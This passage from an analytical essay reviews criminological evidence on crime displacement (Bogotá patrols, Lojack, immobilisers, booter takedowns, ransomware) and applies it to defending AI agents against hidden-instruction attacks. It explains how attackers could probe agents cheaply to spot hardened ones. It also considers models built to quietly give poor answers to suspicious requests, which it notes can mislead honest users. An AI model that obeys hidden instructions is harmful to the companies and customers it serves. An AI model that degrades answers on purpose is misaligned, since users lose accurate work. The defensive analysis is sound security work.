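According to the College of Policing's *Hot spots policing*, a guide from the professional body for police in England and Wales, only one study in the review found statistically significant displacement. This count of significant results has the same weakness as the count of the ten towns. The pooled estimate is better evidence, and it points towards diffusion.

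Together, the reviews are strong evidence that crime does not always move elsewhere. But they are not fully independent, because some of the same evaluations appear in several of them. The evidence on hot spots also comes mostly from the United States, which accounts for 51 of the 65 studies in Braga and colleagues' review.

### Jersey City

Most evaluators focused on whether a measure worked and paid much less attention to the neighbouring streets. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006) made those streets their main subject in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*. From 1997 to 1999, they studied two sites in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with concentrated street prostitution and the other with concentrated drug dealing and violence. Police worked intensively in both sites but not in the catchment areas next to them.

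Police statistics would have missed much of what happened on these streets, since drug buyers and sellers are unlikely to report their sales. The researchers therefore sent observers to the target and catchment areas for more than 6,000 sessions of 20 minutes each. They also interviewed offenders and did fieldwork.

Besides patrolling, the police ran seven operations at the prostitution site in which female officers posed as prostitutes and police arrested the customers (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010, *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*). A fence went up around a wooded area where trouble had been particularly bad, and community groups offered social services and drug treatment. At the drug site, the police department deployed a nine-officer narcotics task force.

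Crime did not move to nearby areas, and the researchers concluded that such an effort would most likely make those areas safer too. In the interviews, offenders gave reasons for not starting again elsewhere, including the danger of working in an area that other offenders controlled. After an earlier crackdown around a London park, prostitutes told a researcher that they had stopped working there and had not moved to the obvious alternative because it was too far away to be worth the trouble.

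Interviews like these are the most direct way to learn why someone did not move, but they are rare. Three criminologists who surveyed the field in 2014 knew of only these two evaluations in which anyone had interviewed offenders. People who agree to talk to researchers are not a random sample, but their answers fit what the observers in Jersey City saw on the streets.

The researchers rightly limited their conclusion to drug and prostitution markets. A dealer who moves six blocks away loses customers, which gives him a reason to stay that a burglar doesn't have.

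### Bogotá

The most important evidence on the other side comes from Bogotá, Colombia, where a new mayor took office in January 2016 after promising to concentrate on the 750 streets with the most crime. For *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to turn this policy into an experiment. They identified 1,919 street segments (stretches between two intersections) with security problems and randomly chose what each would receive.

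Police nearly doubled patrol time on 756 of the segments, from 92 to 169 minutes a day, for eight months. The city also selected 201 segments for better lighting and street cleaning, including 75 of those with extra patrols. With no extra officers, each patrol team spent more time on one or two segments and slightly less on the 130 or so others in its area.

The scale of the experiment matters because displaced crime is hard to see when it spreads out. Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, gives an example in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Suppose a city has 100 hot spots with ten crimes each. Police treat half of them, and crime there disappears. If each treated hot spot's ten crimes spread evenly over 20 neighbouring streets, each of those streets gains only half a crime. All 500 crimes still happen, but an evaluator will see a clear drop of ten crimes at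 each treated spot and a tiny increase nearby that may not be statistically significant.

Earlier hot spots experiments typically treated fewer than 30 places and searched for displacement within about 150 metres. The Bogotá researchers had crime data for every street in the city, so they could compare tens of thousands of street segments within 250 metres of a treated one with segments further away.

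On the treated segments, extra patrols reduced reported crime by about 13% and better city services reduced it by about 18%, though neither result was statistically significant. Together they prevented about 101 crimes. On segments near the extra patrols, reported crime rose by about 0.017 crimes per segment, which comes to 872 crimes across 52,095 segments. Another 42 crimes near the segments with better services bring the total increase to 914. The estimated net effect was therefore an increase of 813 crimes, or about 2% of all crime reported in the city.

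| Type of crime | Estimated citywide change over eight months | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crime | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property crime | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults (also counted as violent crime) | −60 | −159 to +43 |

Every interval in the table includes zero, so none of these changes is statistically significant. The difference between property crime and violent crime is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 7% of the time.

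J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised evaluations, concludes that most of the crime appears to have moved to nearby streets. The estimates don't fit that description well, because the rise of 914 crimes nearby is about nine times the fall of 101 on the treated segments. That gives a displacement share of about 9, as if each prevented crime had led to nine others. Thieves who move to poorer streets may have to steal more often to earn the same amount, but probably not nine times as often. More likely, chance made the rise nearby look too big, the fall on the treated segments look too small, or both.

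Reduced patrols on the other streets can't have caused much of the rise. Each of those street segments lost about a minute of patrol time a day. The researchers estimate that an extra hour of patrol a day prevents about 0.1 crimes per segment over the eight months, so losing a minute would add less than 0.002, about a tenth of the estimated rise.

Blattman and colleagues put more weight on their claim that they can rule out a citywide reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. The published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), lowers that limit to 2%. This is weaker evidence about displacement than it seems, because the citywide reduction would have been less than 2% even if the measures had eliminated crime on the treated segments and none of it had moved. Comparison segments averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months. At that rate, the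 882 treated segments would have had about 655 crimes, or roughly 1.6% of the city's total.

The limit does count against a large diffusion of benefits, in which hot spots policing would make the surrounding streets much safer. The average benefit to neighbouring streets in an earlier version of Braga and colleagues' review is only just inside the range consistent with the Bogotá data. But the experiment is compatible with no displacement at all.

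The evidence of displacement also depends on how the researchers measured exposure to the patrols. In their main analysis, which recorded only whether any patrolled segments were nearby, a rise in crime as large as the one near those segments would occur by chance about 11% of the time. When they counted the nearby patrolled segments instead, the rise disappeared.

*Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) argues that the standard test may give the wrong answer when researchers use it to look for displacement. The test assumes that the patrols had no effect on any street, which lets researchers calculate what crime would have looked like if different streets had been randomly chosen for patrols. But a test for displacement has to allow for an effect on the patrolled streets themselves, and researchers then don't know what crime on those streets would have been without the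 patrols.

### Can the pooled results be trusted?

Blattman and colleagues raise their own statistical objection to the earlier research. Eight of the 13 estimates of displacement or diffusion in that earlier version of the hot spots review had p-values below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times. But half of the studies had treated fewer than 30 places. The Bogotá study did not reach that precision even with hundreds of treated streets.

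They suspect that the smaller studies understated their margins of error. Hot spots tend to be close together, so a bad month in one part of a city affects many of them at once. A researcher who treats these streets as independent overestimates how much information they provide.

Pooling doesn't correct this mistake. If the true standard error in each of the ten towns were 16 points instead of 8, the standard error of the average would be about 5 points, and the evidence for a 10% rise or fall would go from overwhelming to borderline. Some reviewers guard against the problem by doubling the standard errors before they pool. The problem is a good reason to doubt the precision of the pooled estimates, but not a reason to think that the true average effect is displacement. Even after the Bogotá results, diffusion seems about as likely as displacement for the typical place-based measure, though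 there could be many exceptions in both directions.

In Bogotá, reported crime fell by 57% on the 75 street segments that received both patrols and city services. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* gives the figure from the published version as 45.6%. The result is encouraging but deserves similar caution, because 75 segments is a small group and, by chance, they'd had more crime than the others before the experiment began.

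### Which crimes move?

Blattman and colleagues think the contrast between property crime and violent crime reflects how long the motive lasts. A thief who sees a patrol still wants money ten minutes later and can look for it two streets away. Two men about to fight may have calmed down by then. In Bogotá, the mayor's office attributed 81% of homicides in 2015 to fights and 5% to violent robberies.

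If the estimated fall of 60 homicides and sexual assaults is real, the experiment may have been worthwhile even if thefts rose. That fall is about 5% of the city's total, and most people would accept a good deal of extra theft in exchange. But the finding is fragile, and it no longer appears in the abstract of the published version, although Tobón repeats it in his interview.

Other studies that Blattman and colleagues cite support the idea that a lasting motive makes displacement more likely. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. In India, drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. The drivers had no financial motive, but they still had to get home, so displacement seems to depend on whether the person still wants the same thing after the obstacle appears.

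A lasting motive isn't sufficient for displacement, however. The dealers in Jersey City also wanted money and didn't move. Car theft in Medellín, Colombia, is another exception. According to *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), police there raised patrols in 2015 on 384 of 967 hot spots from roughly an hour a day to at least 105 minutes. Blattman and colleagues report small overall effects and no sign that neighbouring streets benefited in general. But car thefts fell on both the patrolled streets and those nearby, even though car thieves usually have a lasting motive.

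Tobón's explanation allows for such cases. When most offenders have a lasting motive, he expects policing particular places to work better if the profits from crime are tied to those places, or if offenders respond strongly to the risk of arrest there. This is the rational choice account reached from a different starting point, and it fits the results from both Colombian cities and Jersey City better than motive alone does.

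### What the reviews could not see

Nearly all of this evidence concerns movement from one place to another. Only 14% of the observations in Guerette and Bowers's review examined whether offenders switched to different targets, and 5% examined whether they switched to different times. But researchers found signs of target displacement in 33% of the cases where they checked for it and of displacement in time in 36%, compared with 23% for displacement to another place.

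The higher rates may arise because researchers checked for those kinds of displacement mainly when they already suspected them. An evaluator who has noticed burglars working later at night has a reason to check the timing of burglaries, while most others never do. The samples are also small. Five per cent of 574 is about 29 observations, so the 36% represents roughly ten of them. Still, it would be wrong to treat the low rate for displacement of place as the rate for displacement in general.

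Target displacement is the form of displacement that matters most for AI agents, and the best evidence on it from streets and buildings is mildly encouraging. Researchers studying a burglary reduction scheme in Liverpool looked separately at protected and unprotected homes in the same area, and found that burglary fell in both groups. A single scheme can't establish a general rule, but this one shows that protecting some homes doesn't necessarily increase burglary at unprotected homes nearby.

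Researchers have also learned little about offenders who travel. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, points out that most research covers small interventions in part of a city and checks only the immediate surroundings. It makes sense to start there, since most street offenders prefer to work close to home. When researchers search a wider area, ordinary variation in crime soon hides a few displaced offences.

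Follow-up periods have usually been short as well. A simple before-and-after comparison would not show whether benefits faded after a few months or whether offenders took a year to find somewhere new.

### Attackers who don't depend on place

The reviews give no displacement share that can be applied to AI agents. They are most useful for showing, more generally, that people with a reason to offend often don't go elsewhere when they meet an obstacle. How far this applies to someone attacking AI agents for profit depends on why street offenders don't.

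Some of these reasons for not moving don't apply well online. The London prostitutes found the next area too far away, but an attacker can email a company in another country as easily as one next door. The Jersey City offenders feared working on someone else's territory, but two attackers can send hidden instructions to the same company without knowing about each other.

Bogotá's thieves are a closer match for people who attack AI deployments, because they wanted money and had plenty of similar targets nearby. The extra patrols did not increase arrests, so the thieves remained free to look for other targets. A filter on an email agent likewise blocks an attack but leaves the attacker free to try elsewhere. If Blattman and colleagues are right that crimes with lasting motives are more likely to move, displacement should be more common among attackers who want money than the reviews suggest.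 But the Bogotá estimates are too uncertain to show how much more common.

The criminological evidence has almost no bearing on mass attackers. Unlike burglars and car thieves, these attackers already send the same hidden text to every company on a list, so they have no unused targets to turn to.

Displaced attacks on AI agents would also be harder to find than displaced burglaries. Suppose hardening prevents 500 successful attacks on the protected deployments, but all 500 are displaced across 10,000 other companies that run similar agents. Each of those companies suffers an average of 0.05 more attacks, a tenth of the increase per street in Tobón's example, and evaluators can't use location to identify the likely victims. They could easily report a large fall in attacks on the hardened deployments and no displacement, even though the total hadn't changed.

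The form of displacement relevant to AI misuse is a change of method, and the street evidence is weakest on this form. Guerette and Bowers found 49 attempts to detect it, most with designs too weak to give a reliable answer. Bowers and colleagues (2004) provide a better example, a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses. Burglars began to get in through the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. Getting in through the front was evidently a poorer substitute, as a weaker chatbot might be for a fraudster. The change also took time to appear, so a developer who checks for new methods only in the first weeks after adding a safeguard could miss them.

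## Does it matter whether attackers can see the defence?

The earlier example of look-alike targets suggested that visible defences should tend to move crime, and hidden ones to reduce it everywhere. Studies of Lojack, a car tracker, come close to testing this. Thieves in the United States had to guess which cars had the tracker, while thieves in Mexico could learn this from advertisements.

### A tracker that thieves couldn't see

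Lojack is a small radio transmitter that installers hide in one of many possible places in a car. It stays silent until the owner reports a theft, when the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with the device, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars. The cars carried no sticker, so a thief choosing between two parked cars had no reason to avoid the one with Lojack.

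Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* studies Lojack, a car-theft precaution that thieves can't see. If Lojack doesn't steer thieves away from the cars that have it, any fall in an area's total car theft benefits all car owners there, including those without the device. Lojack reached Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and ten more markets by the end of 1994, so Ayres and Levitt could compare theft across places and years with and without it. Theft fell sharply in central cities that had Lojack and more modestly in the rest of the state, while other crimes barely changed. NBER puts the fall since Lojack's arrival at 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. It also reports the researchers' estimate that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year.

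That is a large effect for a device that typically covered less than 2% of registered vehicles after five years in a market, according to an estimate cited in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a study for the British Home Office (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016). Lojack could still matter because some thieves steal many cars. Someone who takes 100 cars a year when 2% have Lojack has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does. The risk is greater for chop shops, which dismantle stolen cars for parts. A shop that handles 200 cars a month would take in about four transmitters, any of which could lead the police to the whole operation. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops.

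The main doubt about the American result is that something else may have reduced car theft at the same time. Morgan and colleagues compared the year Lojack arrived in ten states with the year car theft peaked there. In four of the ten, theft peaked before Lojack arrived. In New York City it had already been falling for three years, while in Miami it kept rising for several years afterwards. So Lojack can't have started the national decline. But this is a weak test of Ayres and Levitt's claim, since a device can prevent many thefts without changing the peak year. The best support for their claim comes from Boston, where thefts began to fall in 1986, the year Lojack appeared, while violence kept rising until 1991. Overall, the evidence that Lojack reduced theft is stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction.

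### The same tracker, with publicity

In Mexico, the Lojack company made an exclusive deal with Ford, which fitted the tracker to certain new models in the state of Jalisco from 2001 and in three states in and around Mexico City from 2002. Ford dealers advertised which models had the tracker. It was as well hidden as in Boston, but a thief could infer from the model that a car had one.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, analysed individual thefts that insurers recorded from 1999 to 2004. If thieves move to states without Lojack, the usual comparison of changes in theft between states with and without it overstates its effect. Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 60 in the states with Lojack, and displaced thieves raise them from 100 to 110 elsewhere. The comparison gives a reduction of 50, although thefts fell by only 40 in the states with Lojack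 and by 30 overall.

Gonzalez-Navarro instead compared each group of cars with its own earlier theft rate, allowing for each state's trend and the age of the cars. This method has a different weakness, because anything else that happened to those Ford models at the same time would look like an effect of Lojack. That is less likely because theft rates for these models had been flat beforehand, and Ford executives said they started the programme to sell more cars, not to reduce theft. Using the most distant states as a control group also gave the same estimate of displacement.

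Theft risk fell by 48% for cars with Lojack. The table shows the estimated change in annual thefts, with standard errors in brackets.

| Cars | States with Lojack | States without Lojack |
|---|---|---|
| Ford models in the programme | −119 (2) | +22 (5) |
| All other models | −298 (236) | +42 (49) |

The displacement share in the top row is 22 divided by 119, or 0.18. In the nearest states, theft risk for the same Ford models rose by 156%, while further away the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Eck's familiarity decay hypothesis predicts this pattern. It also makes sense that the thieves kept to particular models if they were supplying a market for parts, since a customer who needs a door for a Ford can't use one from a Nissan.

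The bottom row is much less certain. Thefts of other models in states without Lojack may not have risen at all, or may have risen by more than the 119 thefts that the tracker prevented. In states with Lojack, the estimated fall of 298 thefts would outweigh all the displacement if it were real, but it could easily be due to chance. So the share of 0.18 covers only the one route of displacement that could be measured well. An earlier version of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), covered more Ford models and concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of those prevented. There is good evidence that some thefts moved, but it is uncertain how many.

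The two countries differed in more than visibility. They had different police forces and different markets for stolen cars, and Lojack was in all new cars of the chosen Ford models in Mexico but in very few American cars. A comparison within Mexico avoids these problems. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service. Only 60% did, but all the cars looked the same from the outside. Theft risk was 51% lower in a car's first year, when every car had the service, and 44% lower in its second. Owners who stopped paying seem to have kept most of the protection because thieves couldn't tell which cars were still tracked, although some thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

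### Protection for every new car and home

When every target has a defence, attackers can't avoid it by switching targets, whether or not they can see it. But a defence usually takes years to reach every target, and in the meantime attackers can look for those that don't have it yet.

Electronic immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its key, are invisible from the street, but Dutch thieves could guess which cars had one, according to van Ours and Vollaard (2013) in *The Engine Immobilizer*. The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998, and Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is. Model changes were another clue. In 1998, for example, the Peugeot 206 replaced the 205, which never had an immobiliser as standard.

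The researchers studied thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Manufacturers made the immobiliser standard in different models in different years, which helps separate its effect from those of a car's age and the general trend in theft. Another security feature could distort the estimate only if it spread through each model at about the same time as the immobiliser.

An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) reports a 72% fall in theft for cars with immobilisers, a 26% rise for older cars without them, and a net fall of 46%. These figures are changes in the logarithm of the theft rate, which are close to percentages only when they are small. Converted to percentages, they mean that thieves took cars with immobilisers 51% less often than cars without. Part of that gap arose because thefts of unprotected cars had risen by 30%. Compared with the period before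 immobilisers, the risk to a protected car fell by 37%, close to the net effect of 40% in the published version.

The effect on total theft also depends on how many unprotected cars remain. If half of all cars have immobilisers and the two halves would otherwise be equally attractive to thieves, a 37% fall in thefts of protected cars and a 30% rise in thefts of the others reduce total theft by less than 4%. If nine cars in ten have immobilisers, the total falls by about 30%. The estimated rise for older cars is imprecise, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why a good defence can seem to achieve little for years.

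Morgan and colleagues found something similar across seven countries. Immobilisers appeared in all of them between 1989 and 1992 but took eight to 14 years to reach half of the cars on the road. Trends in recorded thefts varied widely before that halfway point, but in the five years after it, thefts fell by 34% to 46% in every country. In Australia, thieves turned to older cars, and total thefts kept rising until 2001. Other causes probably contributed to the later falls, since other kinds of crime were falling too.

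To protect older cars, Western Australia required anyone buying a used car less than 25 years old from 1999 onwards to make sure it had an immobiliser. By 2008 the cars stolen most often there were less than five years old, compared with 15 to 19 years old in Australia as a whole. Some of the remaining thieves in the countries studied changed their method instead, and broke into houses or robbed drivers to get the keys. This was malign displacement, though it involved far fewer offenders.

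Burglary shows less sign of displacement. The Netherlands has required burglar-resistant doors and windows in all new homes since 1999. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, used survey data to compare homes built before and after the change, and found that the annual risk of burglary fell from 1.1% to 0.8%. To look for displacement, they checked whether older homes were burgled more often if many of the homes around them were new. They found no significant effect in either direction. An earlier version of the paper suggested that burglars avoided older homes right beside the new ones.

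When the researchers counted failed attempts as well as completed burglaries, the new homes had no significant advantage. Many burglars evidently discovered the stronger windows only when they tried to force one. Burglars who can't tell which homes are protected can't deliberately choose unprotected ones, which may be why so little burglary moved to other homes. But the rule prevented only about 10,000 burglaries in nine years, so even if all of them had moved to older homes across the country, the increase would have been hard to detect.

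### A weakness that thieves could recognise

The reverse happened in the United States, where Hyundai and Kia were slow to fit immobilisers. Immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two companies' 2015 car lines and 96% of other manufacturers', according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body. Even so, before 2020 their cars had about the same rate of theft claims as the national average. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) describes how social media videos then showed people how to steal them. In some months, insurers received more than 37 theft claims per 1,000 of the most vulnerable cars (at an annual rate), compared with fewer than three for all makes.

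Anyone could now learn the method and recognise a suitable car by its badge, though the cars were no easier to steal than before. An unprotected target may be fairly safe while few attackers know about its weakness, but that safety can disappear quickly.

In February 2023 the companies began offering a software update that lets the engine start only with a key in the ignition, along with a window sticker to warn thieves. HLDI found 46% fewer theft claims for updated cars than for similar cars without the update, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. Vandalism claims were 50% higher, possibly because thieves damaged cars they then failed to start. If so, some thieves missed the sticker or didn't believe it. The analysis adjusts for differences such as location, model and the driver's age, but owners who get the update may also be more careful about where they park.

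Thefts of cars without the update also fell, even though visible protection on other cars might have pushed thieves towards them. By December 2024, theft claims for all eligible Hyundais were 71% below their mid-2023 peak, although only 41% of the cars had been updated. A 46% reduction on 41% of the cars explains a fall of only about 19%, so most of the decline must have another cause.

HLDI suggests that the update and the publicity around it discouraged thieves from trying any Hyundai or Kia, which would be diffusion of benefits. But the craze might have faded anyway, and there was no group of similar cars to compare whose owners were never offered the update. In either case, people who steal cars to copy a video have less reason to find another target than people who earn a living from stolen parts. IIHS's *Camaro ZL1 tops chart of most-stolen vehicles* (2025) is weak evidence that the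 thieves switched to Camaros, because powerful cars like the Camaro have often topped that list.

### Who pays and who benefits

If a visible defence sends attackers to someone else, its buyer gets the full benefit while other people bear part of the cost. Suppose a filter costs a company $10,000 a year and saves it $15,000 in fraud. If the displacement share is 0.9, other companies lose an extra $13,500. The company gains $5,000 by buying the filter, but total fraud falls by only $1,500, much less than the filter costs.

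Hidden defences have the opposite problem. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional Lojack produced social benefits of up to 15 times its cost, but that the buyer received less than a tenth of those benefits. So even in the best case, the buyer got back less than $1.50 for each dollar spent. Drivers with theft insurance got even less, because the insurer bears most of the loss from a theft. NBER adds that some insurers offered discounts for Lojack, but these were far too small to make up the difference.

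Gonzalez-Navarro likewise notes that Lojack helped other drivers in the United States, where too few people bought it, and harmed some other drivers in Mexico, where more cars had it. Ford's customers don't seem to have valued it much, though. The models with Lojack gained no market share, and Ford cancelled the programme in 2006 to save money.

People don't always buy too much visible protection. Van Ours and Vollaard argue that car owners take too few precautions against rare events like theft, and that this is the main justification for requiring immobilisers. When an attacker steals customers' records through a company's AI agent, the customers suffer much of the harm, so the company may also spend too little on a visible defence, even if some of the attacks it prevents move elsewhere.

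### What an attacker can learn about an AI agent

An attacker can often find out which AI product a company uses before attacking it. Suppliers name their customers, job advertisements mention software, and an agent's replies may reveal the model behind it. Some developers also publish how often test attacks succeed against their models. From this information, an attacker can infer what protection an agent probably has, but not what the operator has added.

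The attacker can learn more by probing. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an ordinary agent obeys 10% of hidden instructions and a hardened one obeys 1%. An attacker sends 44 harmless test instructions, such as requests to open a particular web page, and none of them works. An ordinary agent would resist all 44 only about 1% of the time, while a hardened agent would do so 64% of the time, so the attacker can be fairly confident that this one is hardened. At two cents a test, the probing costs less than a dollar, so even a filter that can't be seen from outside is easy to detect. At $20 a test, it costs $880, nearly as much as the $1,000 prize.

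Attackers who probe a defence need to see the result. An agent that never replies to unknown senders or opens their links reveals much less, because the sender can't tell whether an instruction was blocked or never read. Spending limits, approval rules and fraud checks are also hard to discover from outside, since they may take effect only when the agent tries to make a real payment.

The closest equivalent to Lojack would be a decoy, an agent that looks like any other and seems to obey, but records the attack and reports it. An attacker could identify a decoy only by attacking it, just as a thief could find out whether a car had Lojack only by stealing it. If 2% of agents were decoys, an attacker who sent the same hidden text to agents at 1,000 companies would reach about 20 decoys. Security companies could then block that text for all their customers. Exposing the money mules would achieve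 less, since thieves soon have to replace them anyway. Decoys would do little against an attacker who writes a new text for each victim.

A company that ran a single decoy would mostly be protecting others, so few companies would have reason to pay for one. An email security provider with thousands of customers has more reason to run decoys, because many of the companies that benefit are already paying the provider.

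A refusal is a visible defence, because a fraudster sees it at once and can switch to another chatbot. A developer that quietly monitors accounts, and later closes them or reports them to the police, gives the fraudster less warning. The fraudster might then lose work already done or be arrested, instead of changing tools. But hidden measures can also harm honest users. If a model is designed to give poor answers to requests that look suspicious, a security researcher whose request is wrongly flagged may rely on those answers without knowing they are poor.

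### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy also makes it harder to buy good protection. A company that can't tell which of two email agents is safer can't choose to pay more for it, so suppliers have less reason to spend money on defences. Independent researchers can't find the flaws in a defence they aren't allowed to examine, though criminals may find them anyway. Keeping quiet about a weakness is even riskier. By the time the videos appeared, Hyundai and Kia had been selling vulnerable cars for years, and each one needed an update.

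Defenders can publicise how well a defence works while keeping its location secret. Lojack's makers could advertise that police recovered nearly all the stolen cars fitted with it, because thieves still couldn't tell which cars had it. Lojack deterred thieves only because they knew that some cars carried it. A supplier of decoys could likewise publish how many attacks its decoys catch without revealing which agents are decoys.

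A defence is harder to hide when every customer of one supplier has it, because the supplier's name then reveals it. A published ranking of AI agents by security would help companies choose the safest, but it would also help attackers find the weakest. How much it would help attackers depends on the cost of testing an agent. If they can test one for less than a dollar, they can find the weak ones without a ranking, and keeping the results secret mainly hurts buyers.

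## Do online criminals move more easily than burglars?

A displaced burglar has to learn a new area, but an online criminal whose website closes can open another the same day. The best measurements of what happens after a closure come from studies of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a server or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need little technical skill. Some use booters to disconnect opponents from online games, and teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams.

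### Two waves of takedowns

In December 2022, US authorities seized 49 domains (web addresses) belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023, they seized another 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police to study both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath*. The researchers hosted the warning page that appeared on seized domains, so they could log visits. Commercial traffic estimates showed how many people had used the sites before the seizures and how many used their replacements. To count attacks, the researchers compared four sources: two networks of honeypots (decoy machines that booters try to use to amplify their attacks), alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the running totals that many booters display on their websites.

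Twenty-five of the 48 booters in the first wave came back, after a median of 19 hours. Most of the new domains were the old name with a different ending. But most customers did not follow, and the new domains drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had.

After the takedown, attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for about six weeks at most. The researchers' estimates, adjusted for trend and season, imply a fall ranging from 13% in the booters' own totals to 43% in one of the honeypot networks. A fall of 20–40% for six weeks is equivalent to removing about one to two and a half weeks of normal attacks, or 2–5% of a year's total. This may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four sources also showed a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

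The second wave had no clear effect on attacks. All 11 booters returned, after a median of 42 hours. The first wave had probably driven out the operators who were easiest to discourage, and those who remained had practice at reopening. The median time between registering a new domain and reopening fell from eight hours in the first wave to two in the second.

The seized booters never regained their customers, yet the number of attacks recovered, so other suppliers or other methods must have replaced them. Two large booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves of seizures. They didn't pick up the lost business after the first wave, and most of the recovery came from small new sites. A customer who switches to one of these sites is displaced to a different tool, but the change among suppliers is mostly replacement, since one seller leaves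 and another takes the business.

It is less clear how many customers switched. Of about 650,000 internet addresses that reached the warning page, three-quarters visited only one seized site. Some of those visitors may have given up, but others may have gone straight to a booter that was still open, where the researchers couldn't see them.

An earlier operation, in December 2018, affected the market differently. The FBI seized 15 booter domains, and two of the three largest booters closed. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Some customers moved to smaller booters and overwhelmed them, which limited displacement for a while. The remaining large booter eventually held about 60% of the market. Vu and colleagues put the recovery at about six weeks, but both studies found that the effect was temporary.

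### Warning the customers

British police had tried a cheaper approach a year earlier. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned young users that denial-of-service attacks are illegal, and the campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, indexing both to the same starting level. In 2017 the British index grew about 60% as fast as the American one. During the advertising campaign, growth sped up in America but stopped in Britain, where it resumed a few months after the adverts ended.

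Other events can't easily explain the difference. In the week before Christmas 2017, a British court sentenced a teenager for his part in a booter called vDOS, but the fall in attacks that followed lasted only three weeks. In April 2018 police closed Webstresser, then the largest booter, but this reduced attacks on American targets more than on British ones. Still, the result comes from a single campaign and a comparison between two countries, and Vu and colleagues note that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed effects.

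The adverts probably caused little displacement because they mainly reached people who had not yet used a booter. These people had no habit to continue elsewhere and no subscription to replace. Collier and colleagues think new customers were driving the growth in attacks. Existing customers seem to have carried on, since British attacks levelled off but did not fall. If the adverts mainly deterred newcomers, that would also explain why the effect faded, because people who started searching for booters after June saw no warning.

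### Ransomware groups and their affiliates

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers demand payment for the key. Most groups also steal the data and threaten to publish it. If a victim refuses to pay, the group usually names the victim on a public leak site, which gives researchers a record of the group's activity.

*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, analysed 12,250 victims listed by 134 ransomware groups between December 2019 and March 2024. It also compiled 29 interventions against these groups, including arrests, sanctions, server seizures and the release of free decryption tools. Twelve came after the group had already stopped or changed its name. After the other 17, the group continued in eight cases, stopped in seven and rebranded in two. A few groups are counted more than once because the authorities acted against them repeatedly. The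 researchers concluded that displacement was limited.

The figures don't show how often the interventions caused a group to stop. The researchers tested whether the proportion that stopped was greater than zero, but ransomware groups often close without police intervention. According to industry figures that Meurs and colleagues cite, the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. A more informative test would compare these groups with similar ones that the authorities left alone.

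The evidence on groups that continued is also weak. Their victim counts did not fall significantly, and the researchers compared totals over periods of different lengths. BlackBasta listed 382 victims before a free decryption tool appeared and 42 afterwards, but the records end nine weeks after the tool came out. Cl0p listed 66 victims before police arrested six people in June 2021 and 464 in the nearly three years that followed. Victims who pay usually don't appear on a leak site, so a shorter list can also mean more victims paid.

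The most serious problem in measuring displacement is that leak sites identify groups, not the people who carry out the attacks. Many groups rent their software to affiliates, who break into victims' networks and keep most of the ransom. When a group closes, its affiliates can join another. Suppose a group has ten affiliates who each attack ten organisations a year, and seven of them join rivals after the police close it. Under Meurs and colleagues' method, the group would count as having stopped without rebranding, although 70 of its 100 yearly attacks would continue under other names.

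Later evidence suggests that such movement is common. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) reports more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and a steady rise in attacks that year. It describes affiliates and administrators who work across several brands, and groups that close or rename themselves sooner than before. BlackBasta's leak sites went offline after someone leaked its internal chats, but Europol expects its members to continue under another name.

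LockBit shows how a ransomware brand can decline while the crime continues. The police disrupted it in 2024, and Europol reports that it had limited success in rebuilding during 2025. Meanwhile, a rival called Qilin became dominant and offered affiliates 80–85% of each ransom. It isn't known how many of Qilin's affiliates came from LockBit, and total attacks might have risen even faster without the police operation. But judging the operation by LockBit's victims alone would greatly overstate its effect.

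### Chip cards

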